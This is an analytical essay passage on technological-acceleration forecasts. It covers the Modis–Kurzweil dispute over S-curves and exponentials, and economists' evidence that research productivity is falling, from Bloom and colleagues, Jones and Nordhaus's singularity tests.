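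Paradiso used Bunch and Hellemans as one of his main sources, so his list is closer to Huebner's, though far smaller. He extended a 1948 list by the historian of science Samuel Lilley, who scored each invention from 0.1 to 1 according to its effect on industry. Paradiso counted inventions per decade and not per person. Dividing his counts by mid-decade world population allows a rough comparison with Huebner's equation:

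| Decade | Inventions in Paradiso's list | Per billion people per year | Huebner's equation, mid-decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 26 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| 1970s | 25 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| 1980s | 37 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 1990s | 45 | 0.8 | 6.7 |

Huebner's rate falls by about 40% over these decades, while Paradiso's dips in the 1970s and then recovers. With only 133 inventions, the exact figures mean little, and information technology accounts for much of the recovery. Paradiso stopped at 2000 because he found the principal inventions increasingly hard to pick out as he approached that year. Still, Huebner and Paradiso consulted the same reference book and arrived at different trends because they set different thresholds for importance.

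The Adam Smith Institute reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a survey of eminent people and works. This supports Huebner, so his series does not just reflect the peculiarities of one book. But Murray's survey stops at 1950, before most of the decline in Huebner's curve, and two series that rise together for centuries will correlate strongly even if they differ in the last few decades.

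Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, call the debate between Huebner and Modis one of the important ones in the field. They measure technological growth differently, by dividing the past 40,000 years into phases of production and counting the transitions per unit of time. The rate follows a simple hyperbola with a singularity in the early twenty-second century. They attribute the apparent slowdown since the 1970s to a fluctuation within a long cycle, and expect a new acceleration after the 2030s. Because there are so few transitions, the result depends heavily on where they draw the boundaries between phases. It shares this weakness with Modis's milestones, and it lacks the length that is the one clear advantage of Huebner's list.

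## Modis against Kurzweil, 2006 to 2012: is every exponential the start of an S-curve?

Huebner inferred a limit to innovation from one bell curve. Modis made the more general claim that every growth process in nature follows an S-curve, so an exponential trend is only the early part of one. Modis (2006) used this claim to criticize Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity Myth*, his review of the book for *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He expanded the criticism in his 2012 chapter, which was published with Kurzweil's reply.

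Modis and Kurzweil both accept that no exponential lasts forever. Kurzweil expects computing to reach its physical limits long after 2045, so his forecast is compatible with an S-curve that has a high enough ceiling. To rule out his singularity, Modis had to show that the ceiling is too low for it.

### Fifteen lists and a high R²

Modis also objected to Kurzweil's evidence. He had collected the lists of events that Kurzweil plotted, and not all of them were independent. Kurzweil added another list from a later Modis article and, according to Modis, boasted of 15 independent sources. The added list was the average of thirteen of the others, so it contributed no new information, but its points fell close to the trend and made the agreement look better than it was.

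Kurzweil also printed R² values, the square of the correlation coefficient, on his exponential fits. R² is close to 1 when two quantities rise together in nearly fixed proportion, even if their curves don't coincide. Modis pointed out that an almost vertical line and an almost horizontal one are perfectly correlated.

The problem is worse on a logarithmic scale, where almost any steadily rising series looks fairly straight. A logistic curve that starts at 1, initially grows at 2% a year and has a ceiling of 10 reaches half its ceiling after a century, when its growth rate has almost halved. Yet a straight line fitted to its logarithm at ten-year intervals over that century has an R² of 0.994.

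Modis preferred chi-square, and used it to compare how well the two curves fit US gross domestic product (GDP). The logistic scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250. This favours the logistic, but both scores are poor. For a good fit, chi-square should be close to the number of data points, and yearly figures since 1929 would have given Modis only about 80. Either his error estimates were far too small or neither curve describes the American economy.

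He was also suspicious of Kurzweil's double exponential, because it appeared only in measures that divide performance by price. Suppose that performance rises along one logistic while price falls along another. The percentage growth rate of performance per dollar is then:

α(1 − p) + βq

α is the initial growth rate of performance, and p is the share of its ceiling already reached. β is the fastest rate at which the price falls, and q is the share of the price fall that has happened so far. The total can rise for a while as the price fall speeds up, which would look like a double exponential on a chart, but it can never exceed α + β. Modis made the same point without algebra. By 2024 Kurzweil was describing his own chart as a straight line, which supports Modis.

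### At least sevenfold growth

Modis's central argument asks how far along an S-curve the bend becomes visible. Let X be a logistic with ceiling M, growth rate α and midpoint t₀, and write u for e^(α(t − t₀)). Then:

X = M·u / (1 + u)

Early on, u is tiny, and the curve is almost identical to the exponential E = M·u. The share of the ceiling reached is p = X/M = u/(1 + u), which rearranges to u = p/(1 − p). The matching exponential therefore exceeds the logistic by:

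(E − X) / X = u = p / (1 − p)

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds logistic by | Ceiling, relative to present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| 5% | 5% | 20 times |
| 10% | 11% | 10 times |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 times |
| 20% | 25% | 5 times |
| 50% | 100% | 2 times |

Modis describes the excess as a fraction of the ceiling, but the numbers he printed are fractions of the current level, as in this formula.

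Modis expected most readers to agree that nobody could overlook a 15% gap between an exponential and an S-curve. If so, a trend that still looks exponential has reached less than 13% of its ceiling, which must be at least 7.7 times the present level. He rounded this to seven.

In practice, slowing can go unnoticed for longer, because the forecaster doesn't know which exponential the S-curve first followed and has to fit one to data that may already include some slowing. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative US oil production about as well as a logistic until 1951, when the total had reached around 20% of his estimated ceiling. On that evidence, if growth still looks exponential, its ceiling is at least about five times the current level.

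The calculation gives no maximum. A trend that has covered a trillionth of the distance to its ceiling differs from an exponential by one part in a trillion, so it looks at least as exponential as one that has covered a tenth. If anything, the result helps Kurzweil, because it implies that a trend that still looks exponential has some growth left before it reaches its ceiling.

### How the knee turned a minimum into a maximum

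Modis nevertheless concluded that only about tenfold growth remained. He based this limit on the knee in Kurzweil's exponential curve, even though he had argued in 2006 that the knee's position depends only on the scale of the graph.

He then gave his own definition of the knee, as the level at which a growing trend begins to have a very serious impact on society, and admitted that this was subjective. Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, puts the knee between 10% and 13% of the ceiling. The upper figure comes from the visible bend. The lower comes from a comparison with a tree seedling, which a rabbit can eat or a larger animal can trample until the seedling reaches about a tenth of its final height. Kurzweil had said that many trends were approaching their knee, so Modis inferred that they had between seven and ten times their present size left to grow.

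His own examples don't stay within those limits. These are the levels at which he put the knee, as a share of the ceiling:

| Trend | 2006 paper | 2012 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8% | 8% |
| US oil production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per processor | 3% | 12.5% |

The two population figures depend on whether the explosion began in 1950, with 2.5 billion people, or centuries earlier, with 700 million. The transistor figure rose because Modis first allowed for five more doublings and later for three. He took both numbers from industry expectations about when Moore's law would end, so this example assumes the nearby ceiling it is supposed to demonstrate.

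Transistors also contradict the seedling argument. At his own rate of one doubling every two years, a processor in 1990 had about a thousandth as many transistors as one in 2010. Offices across the rich world already had computers on their desks in 1990, though the seedling argument implies that computers could not have mattered much to society then.

The kind of measure on which Kurzweil based his dates has since exceeded the tenfold maximum. Even at Epoch AI's slower estimate of one doubling every 2.46 years, graphics processors did more than twelve times as much arithmetic per dollar in 2021 as in 2012.

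In 2006 Modis had used a looser factor of up to 100. Applied to his milestones, it put the peak rate of change at the fourth future milestone, around 2020, when milestones would be arriving every six months. His logistic fit had put the peak around 1990 and the next milestone in the 2030s. He said the two estimates agreed well, given how crude the methods were. But the first implies another 25 years of runaway acceleration, while the logistic fit implies that the slowdown had already begun.

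### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Modis needed the knee because the data did not reveal the ceiling directly. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why data usually don't. While a quantity is a tiny share of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate barely falls, whatever the ceiling is. Early data therefore measure the initial growth rate well but contain almost no information about the ceiling. Data from past the midpoint measure the ceiling well but contain little information about the initial growth rate.

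Real processes need not be logistic, which makes their ceilings even harder to estimate from early data. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a quantity that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. They draw such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four coincide until the lowest begins to bend, so no one could tell them apart before then, even with perfect measurements.

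They also simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to the case numbers as it spread. Fits made before the true midpoint kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. More generally, early estimates of a ceiling tend to drift towards twice the current level, which is roughly what a forecaster might guess from the current level alone. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early on. One of their published examples is a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. When they wrote, a little over a year later, the true number was at least ten times as high.

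Modis and Alain Debecker fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to measure how large the errors could be. Their rule of thumb, reported in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true value, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%.

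That result is useful for a process past its midpoint, but it is circular for an apparent exponential, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't know whether the data cover half the curve. The 20% also leaves out the risk that the process isn't logistic.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) writes that he had seen later data overturn excellent fits, and he warns that all fitting programs are generally biased towards a low ceiling. To compensate, he would make several fits with different weights on the data and keep the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years, though he noted this was within the expected error.

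In his 2012 chapter, Modis fitted S-curves to world population over two periods. Data from 1900 to 2009 gave a ceiling of about 9 billion. Data from the year 0 to 2000, at fifty-year intervals, gave a ceiling of 1,750 billion, reached around the year 2700. Modis gave an uncertainty of up to 75% on the larger figure, with 90% confidence, but even the bottom of that range, about 440 billion, is nearly fifty times the other estimate. He suggested that further S-curves might follow the present one, in which case 9 billion would be the ceiling of only the present curve, and cited a calculation by his colleague Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support a trillion people.

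### S-curves inside S-curves

Kurzweil relied on a succession of S-curves, in which each new technology takes over as the last one levels off. Modis replied that such a series itself traces a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples were the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italy's railways in three waves.

Both examples have an obvious limit, because chemists could find only so many stable elements and Italy has only so much room for track. They show that a series of S-curves can share a ceiling, but not that every series must reach one soon.

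Modis also proposed a way to tell how close the larger curve is to its ceiling. In his model, the steps are longest around the middle of that curve and shorter towards both ends. By this reasoning, a labourer who loads computers into trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

In the same model, steps of that length also occur when the process is only 13% complete, so the labourer has to assume that the longest step is already in the past. Modis made this assumption about Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longer than any other version, and its successors were lasting little more than half as long, so he judged the technology to be between 69% and 80% exhausted and expected it to end by the late 2020s. But Microsoft then took six years to replace Windows 10, released in 2015, with Windows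 11 in 2021, longer than the five years it took to replace XP.

### Society as a brake

The 2012 chapter adds that society restrains runaway trends, often without anyone planning it. American deaths in car accidents rose steeply until the mid-1920s, then fluctuated around 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years, although the number of cars kept growing. Modis took this as the level Americans would tolerate. He attributed the decline after 1980 to people flying instead of driving.

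Modis made a successful forecast about AIDS. In the late 1980s, when some people feared for the survival of the species, he fitted a logistic curve to US data up to 1988 and forecast that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, with the growth almost complete by 1994. Data from the next ten years confirmed that it had levelled off by 1995, and deaths then declined as treatment improved.

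This is good evidence that a logistic can describe an epidemic, but much weaker evidence for Modis's explanation, "subconscious collective concern". An epidemic can also level off because the people most exposed to it have already caught it or changed their behaviour.

It is also unclear whether a mechanism that slows harmful growth would slow the growth of cheap computing, which people want more of. Modis answered that they would eventually stop wanting more, just as nobody now demands thinner pocket calculators. That may happen, but he gave no way to estimate when.

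### Modis's forecasts against the record

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS levels off near 2.3% of US deaths | Levelled off by 1995 | Held |
| Internet use outside the US and EU stops at 33% | About 73% or more in 2026 | Failed |
| Transistors per processor grow less than eightfold after 2012 and level off by the late 2020s | Far more than eightfold by 2024 | Ceiling failed, date still open |
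| Growth of US GDP slows from 2013 | Faster in the next decade than in the one before | Failed so far |
| World population levels off near 9 billion | 8.3 billion and rising | Open |

The internet forecast is the easiest to check. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), Modis declared the boom years over and said that significant growth outside the US and Europe would not come for a couple of decades. In 2012 he wrote that American use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population and that the EU would not rise much above 67%. He expected the rest of the world to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He accepted that Africa, China and India would eventually go higher, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

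The predicted slow decade did not happen. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that compiles the official figures, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, use the internet in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). Even if all of the roughly 800 million people in the US and EU are online, about 73% of people elsewhere are too. High-income countries average 93%, so the ceilings of 72% and 67% also look wrong. Low-income countries, at 32%, have almost reached the ceiling Modis expected for the rest of the world as a whole.

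The share of people using the internet worldwide was 15% in 2005, passed 25% in 2009 and passed 50% in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). It rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year over that period and has grown faster since. The number of users grew by more than 240 million in 2025, according to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025).

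Modis went wrong because he had to estimate the ceiling from the data and mistook a pause in growth for the limit, not because he used a logistic curve. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) applied a logistic curve to the share of the world's population online, with a ceiling of 100%, and put saturation no earlier than 2030. A curve with that ceiling, drawn through 15% in 2005 and Asymco's figure of 35% for 2012, gives a little over 80% in 2026, close to the actual 76%. Asymco didn't have to estimate the ceiling from the data, since no more than everybody can go online.

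For transistors, Modis forced the curve to level off by the late 2020s, so he assumed the date rather than deriving it. He expected less than eightfold further growth. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which he cited in support of the S-curve, had about 3 billion transistors, which puts his ceiling below 25 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion. The comparison is imperfect, because Modis tracked Intel's microprocessors and Blackwell is a graphics processor made from two joined pieces of silicon, but each piece alone has about four times as many transistors as his ceiling allowed.

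His curve for US GDP had its midpoint around 2013, after which annual increases in GDP should have shrunk. Instead, GDP grew by roughly 2.4% a year over the next decade, faster than in the decade before. Part of the difference was recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, so this is a weaker test than the other two.

Modis may yet be right about world population. The UN projects a peak 14% above his ceiling, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect one close to it.

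For the internet, transistors, GDP and Nobel laureates, growth went beyond the ceiling or midpoint that Modis had estimated, as one would expect from the bias he described in 2007.

### Kurzweil's reply

In the reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said Modis was attacking a straw man. He had never said that every exponential goes on forever, and had discussed the S-curves of individual technologies in five sections of his book. He said his law concerned the capacity and price-performance of information technology, so car deaths, AIDS, population, nuclear power and GDP were irrelevant. He rejected the number of internet users as a measure because it was bound to saturate, and transistors per chip because it belonged to a single technology. The right measure, he argued, was calculations per second per constant dollar, which had "not shown any slow down".

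Most of this is fair. Modis could have tested computing power per dollar directly, but instead he listed other things that had levelled off. He also admitted in 2006 that he "got fed up" around page 150 of Kurzweil's book and stopped reading. But the book included charts of American GDP and internet growth, and listed Moore's law among the exponentials nearing their knee. Kurzweil had used such trends as evidence of acceleration, so he could hardly dismiss them once they began to slow.

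Kurzweil also objected to the charge that he equated intelligence with speed of calculation. He pointed to about a hundred pages on software, and to a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a speedup of roughly 1,000 times and better algorithms for roughly 43,000 times. This is one favourable benchmark, but it shows that better software could make computers more capable even if hardware stopped improving.

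Kurzweil's claim that the price-performance trend was speeding up has held up less well. The chart in his reply ended in 2008, and later data show continued growth without further acceleration. He added that physics allows a trillions-fold improvement. Modis's formula can't rule that out, but the possibility doesn't show that engineers will achieve it by 2045.

Vinge contributed a short comment asking what level of computing and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would reach it. A ceiling on progress prevents a singularity only if it lies below that level. Modis had no reliable way to estimate the ceiling, and Kurzweil had chosen the level for 2045 by judgement, so neither could answer Vinge's questions by extending a curve.

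## Economists measure research effort and test for acceleration

Modis, Kurzweil and Huebner all measured the results of technical progress, such as milestones, calculations per dollar or entries in a reference book. None of them measured the research effort directly, though Huebner used school budgets as a rough substitute. A trend can hold steady for decades while each gain takes more people than the last, and a chart of results won't show this. Economists have since compared progress with the effort behind it.

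### The burden of knowledge

New researchers must learn much of what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. If this burden grows, people should start innovating later, specialise more narrowly and rely more on colleagues with other specialities. In records of American inventors, Jones found that over time they received their first patent at an older age, specialised more and worked in larger teams.

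Jones also studied a century of Nobel Prize winners and outstanding inventors. According to *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* (2005), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the average age at which they did their great work rose by five or six years over the century. After Jones allowed for changes in field and nationality, the rise was about eight years. He found that this happened mainly because the young produced less, with no relative gain after middle age, rather than because an ageing population contained more 50-year-olds. The ages of top athletes, whom he used for comparison, did not shift. The rules of their sports stay the same, so they have no growing body of knowledge to master.

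Jones estimated that an innovator's lifetime potential fell by 30% over the twentieth century. That decline would have lowered Huebner's rate from 15.7 events per billion people in 1900 to about 11 in 2000, but Huebner's equation gives 5.9. The comparison is loose because Jones's figure is per innovator, while Huebner's is per person worldwide. Still, longer training alone probably doesn't explain Huebner's curve.

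### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used a similar idea against Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought it unlikely that any of these would succeed by 2045.

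They doubted that neuroscience would progress fast enough because of what they called the "complexity brake", the need for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as scientists go deeper into a natural system. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain is becoming harder to understand as researchers learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

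Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its finished wiring, because the whole human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. He said the wiring repeats a limited number of patterns, so engineers need to learn only those. The genome's size is a good reason to think that the design is compact, but a short description can still be hard to decipher. Biologists have the whole genome and still can't explain how it builds a brain.

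The dispute mattered less for AI than either side expected. Most AI progress since 2011 has come from training large neural networks on data, which developers did without a detailed account of the brain. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience without slowing AI much. Allen and Greaves did not estimate how strong it is in any field.

### Dividing growth by researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, the Stanford economist Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

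Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a steady 35% a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, an increase that a chart of transistor counts would not show. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18.

In the paper's *Online Appendix*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) describe collecting the research spending of more than 35 companies and using each company's share of semiconductor patents to estimate how much of it went into chips. These estimates are rough, especially for conglomerates, but only very large errors could remove an eighteenfold rise.

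They applied the same method to farming. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on them grew much faster. Research productivity fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, whether they counted only seed research or also included crop protection research. For cotton, it fell on the narrower measure but rose on the broader one.

In medicine, the number of new drugs approved in the US each year showed little trend for decades, although research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, for an overall decline by a factor of five. A count of new drugs gives minor and major drugs equal weight, which is also a weakness of Huebner's list, so Bloom and colleagues also compared the decline in deaths from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications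 on each disease.

For publicly traded companies, they measured results by growth in sales, market value, employment, and sales per employee. Under the appendix's cautious assumption about wages, described below, research productivity fell on all four measures, by 3% to 14% a year over three decades.

### How steeply returns diminish

A fall in research productivity does not reveal how quickly ideas become harder to find, because that also depends on how far the technology has advanced. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, separates the two with this equation:

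A′/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because some duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder each percentage gain becomes as technology improves. If λ is 1, each doubling of A multiplies the research needed for the same growth rate by 2^β.

The table uses the appendix's cautious assumption that skilled wages grew 1% a year faster than in the main series. This lowers the estimated growth in research effort and makes the fall in productivity smaller. The last column is calculated from β.

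| Field | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β | Research needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Firms, by sales | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 | 2 times |
| US agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
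| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.3% | 5.5 | 45 times |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |

With the original wage series, β is about 3 for the economy and still 0.2 for chips. Diminishing returns are therefore far milder for chips, even though their research productivity fell faster. Each doubling of chip density required only about 15% more research than the last, but over about 21 doublings that compounds to roughly an 18-fold increase. The productivity of the US economy doubled only about twice in 85 years, and each doubling required much more research than the last. The very high values for crops also come from about one doubling of yields, so they are a poor guide to how much research a second doubling would require.

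The same estimates give the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. It equals λ/β, or about 5 for chips and about a third for the economy. Chip density grew by 35% a year, about five times as fast as research effort, which grew by nearly 7%. Assuming that λ equals 1 doesn't affect r, because a lower λ would reduce the estimate of β in proportion.

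Kurzweil's 2001 model assumed that the yearly gain in knowledge is proportional to computing power, which corresponds to a β of 1. The estimated β for chips is lower than that. The estimate for the economy is above 2, the value at which Kurzweil's feedback produces only linear growth. The comparison is inexact because his research input was computing power, while Bloom and colleagues counted people, but it suggests that his assumption was too pessimistic for chips and too optimistic as a general law.

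### What "harder to find" means

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a percentage growth rate should be the benchmark. The choice matters a great deal for chips, because a 35% increase adds about a thousand transistors to a chip with a few thousand, but more than a billion to one with several billion. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while the number of transistors added each year rose about three-millionfold, so each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors by the end of the period.

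This objection has less force for the economy as a whole. Charles Jones points out that when β is about 3, even equal absolute gains in productivity become harder to achieve. For chips, past discoveries made the next absolute gain easier, but not by enough to keep percentage growth steady without extra staff.

The average graduate may also become less talented as more people go to college, so the average graduate wage may understate how much wages have risen for equally able researchers. The appendix's faster wage growth addresses this concern, as does a version that divides spending by GDP per person instead, and neither changes the overall picture. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, ran its own check with another deflator and cites later work by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that applied the method to China and Germany.

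It is harder to tell which part of the process has weakened. Researchers have to produce an idea, and businesses then have to use it to raise output. If patents, regulation or weak competition slow the second stage, measured research productivity falls even when scientists find ideas as easily as before. This is a serious problem for the economy-wide estimate, because productivity growth depends on much besides research. It matters less for transistor counts and crop yields, which measure technical results more directly.

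### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Researchers can use citations to judge ideas before they reach the market. In "Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time", published in *Nature* in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, a score based on whether later work that cites a paper also cites that paper's references. The paper seems to have built on earlier research if later work cites both, and to have replaced that research if later work cites only the paper.

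To calculate the score, they collected the later works that cite the paper, its references, or both. A work that cites only the paper counts as +1, one that cites both counts as −1, and one that cites only the references counts as 0. The score is the average, so it runs from −1 to 1. The average score five years after publication fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 79% to 92%, depending on the field, for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of works grew enormously.

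Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that missing data had created the decline. If a database records no references for a paper, it can't count later work as citing them, so every citation of the paper counts as +1 and the paper gets the maximum score. Such gaps are more common in older records. If papers with complete records always average 0.05, and the share of papers with missing references falls from 10% to 1%, the overall average falls nearly 60%, from about 0.15 to 0.06, even though the research hasn't changed.

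Holst and colleagues found that a plotting error left papers with missing references out of the original paper's charts of the scores, although the calculated averages included them. Most of the source documents they looked up did contain references. They also found that even randomly shuffled citations reproduced the decline if the papers with missing references stayed in the data.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing works without references, even with the data and methods their critics preferred. They also said the critics' database contained nearly three times as many such works as their own. The remaining decline could still be much smaller than the original one, because in a sample of millions even a slight trend is statistically significant. Reference lists have also grown longer. The more references a paper has, the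 more likely later authors are to cite at least one of them, which lowers the paper's score regardless of what it contributed.

The decline itself therefore seems more certain than its size. The fall of more than 90% should not count as a measure of how much science has slowed. The steady number of highly disruptive works is closer to what Bloom and colleagues found, since it also suggests that a much larger research effort produces roughly the same output. But gaps in the older records make that number uncertain too.

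### Nordhaus's six tests

Growth has so far needed more and more researchers, but cheaper computing might eventually replace scarce human labour throughout the economy. William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, tested for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which computing and artificial intelligence cause economic growth to accelerate sharply.

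The key question for Nordhaus is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, cheaper computers account for a shrinking share of income, and the tasks that still need people limit growth. If it is above 1, businesses use so much of the cheaper input that its share of income rises towards 100%, and human labour no longer limits growth.

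In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a typical simulation from the paper. The labour supply is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. With constant labour, output then grows as follows:

growth of output = capital's share of income × (10% + growth of the capital stock)

If the capital stock grows by 3% a year, output grows by 4.3% when capital earns a third of income and by 11.7% when it earns nine-tenths. Faster output growth pays for more investment, which makes the capital stock grow faster. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, so this route to a singularity doesn't need Kurzweil's accelerating technology.

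The model also predicts signs that should appear well before the explosion. With an elasticity of 1.25 and the same 3% growth in capital, the ratio of capital income to labour income rises by 2.6% a year. Capital's share would then grow from a third to a half in about 27 years, a change that a statistician could easily detect.

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the tests and their results:

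| As a singularity approaches | What the data showed | Consistent with acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising slowly | Yes |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Slow price falls outside computing | No |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | No |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | It was rising slowly | Yes |
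| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | No |

Four of the six tests gave evidence against a singularity. Even the two favourable trends would take about a century to reach the levels the model requires, so Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not occur before 2100.

The date is much weaker evidence than the four-to-two count because it comes from extending slow trends for a century, although the model predicts that growth will speed up during that time. The favourable results may also have other causes. Capital's share can rise because companies gain market power or housing becomes more expensive, even if no machine replaces a worker.

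The four negative results are stronger evidence against the claim that computers were already accelerating the economy than against the possibility that a new technology could do so. A technology that can do work earlier computers could not might raise the elasticity itself. Nordhaus's data predate the recent spread of general-purpose AI systems, so they could not show such a change. An economist who repeats the tests with new data should look first at productivity growth and wages, which would speed up together under the model.

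### Steady growth from rising effort

Huebner and Bloom's team both concluded that innovation is becoming harder, but their measures can imply opposite forecasts. In Charles Jones's "quality ladder", each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so a constant number of innovations per year produces exponential growth. Huebner's equation gives 26 innovation events in 1900 and 36 in 2000. On a quality ladder, technology would therefore be growing exponentially at a slightly higher rate in 2000 than in 1900, even though Huebner's rate of innovation per person fell by more than 60%.

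Likewise, research productivity in chipmaking fell by a factor of 18, but chip density kept growing at a steady rate because companies hired enough researchers to compensate.

This compensation can't continue indefinitely if all the researchers are people. Charles Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950. The rest came from better education, better use of workers and capital, and a rising share of people doing research, none of which can increase forever. In his model, long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth. With a β of 3 and the simplest values for the other constants, income per person grows a third as fast as population. At today's world population growth of 0.9% a year, income per person would grow about 0.3% a year, compared with the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years.

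Jones does not treat this as a forecast for any particular year. Many talented people in China, India and elsewhere have never had the chance to do research, and giving them that chance could sustain growth for a long time. Like Alexander, he thinks growth could speed up if AI replaced people as researchers.

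## The milestone series re-analysed, 2011 to 2026

Milestone forecasts are easier to test than economic models because anyone can check them when the predicted dates arrive. Since Modis published his forecasts in 2002, other researchers have refitted curves to his list of milestones, and he has revised both the list and his own curve.

In 2011 Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas published "How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?" According to Modis, they studied profound social changes over shorter periods, some driven by technology and others simply by people. He counts their work as support for his view that complexity will decline. The support is indirect, because changes over shorter periods can't show whether a curve through all of history has peaked.

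### Two lists and one hyperbola

Korotayev, a social scientist in Moscow, re-analysed the milestones in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He took Modis's list in the form Kurzweil used, which leaves out the Big Bang. For each milestone he calculated y, the rate in milestones per year, as the reciprocal of the gap before the next one. He then looked for the singular date that made y best fit a power law in x, the number of years left until that date. He did the same for a list by Alexander Panov, a Moscow physicist.

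| List | Best fit | Singular date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil, 27 milestones | y = 2.054 / x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov, 20 milestones | y = 1.886 / x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Both exponents are almost exactly 1, so both curves are simple hyperbolas. Kurzweil drew a hyperbola in his 2005 book to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity, but he didn't notice that the milestones he had presented a few pages earlier also followed one.

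Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated their milestones, and took the lists seriously only when both gave nearly the same equation. Panov worked independently of Modis, and none of the 30 works he cited, 18 of them by Russian scientists writing in Russian, was among Modis's sources. The lists also differ between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones, Panov has seven, and few match.

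This agreement makes it unlikely that one compiler's tastes produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by both compilers. Both worked shortly after 2000, and if people remember recent events more fully than distant ones, both lists would converge on a date soon after that. The agreement on dates also depends on the method used. Panov had earlier applied a different method to the same list and put the singularity in 2004.

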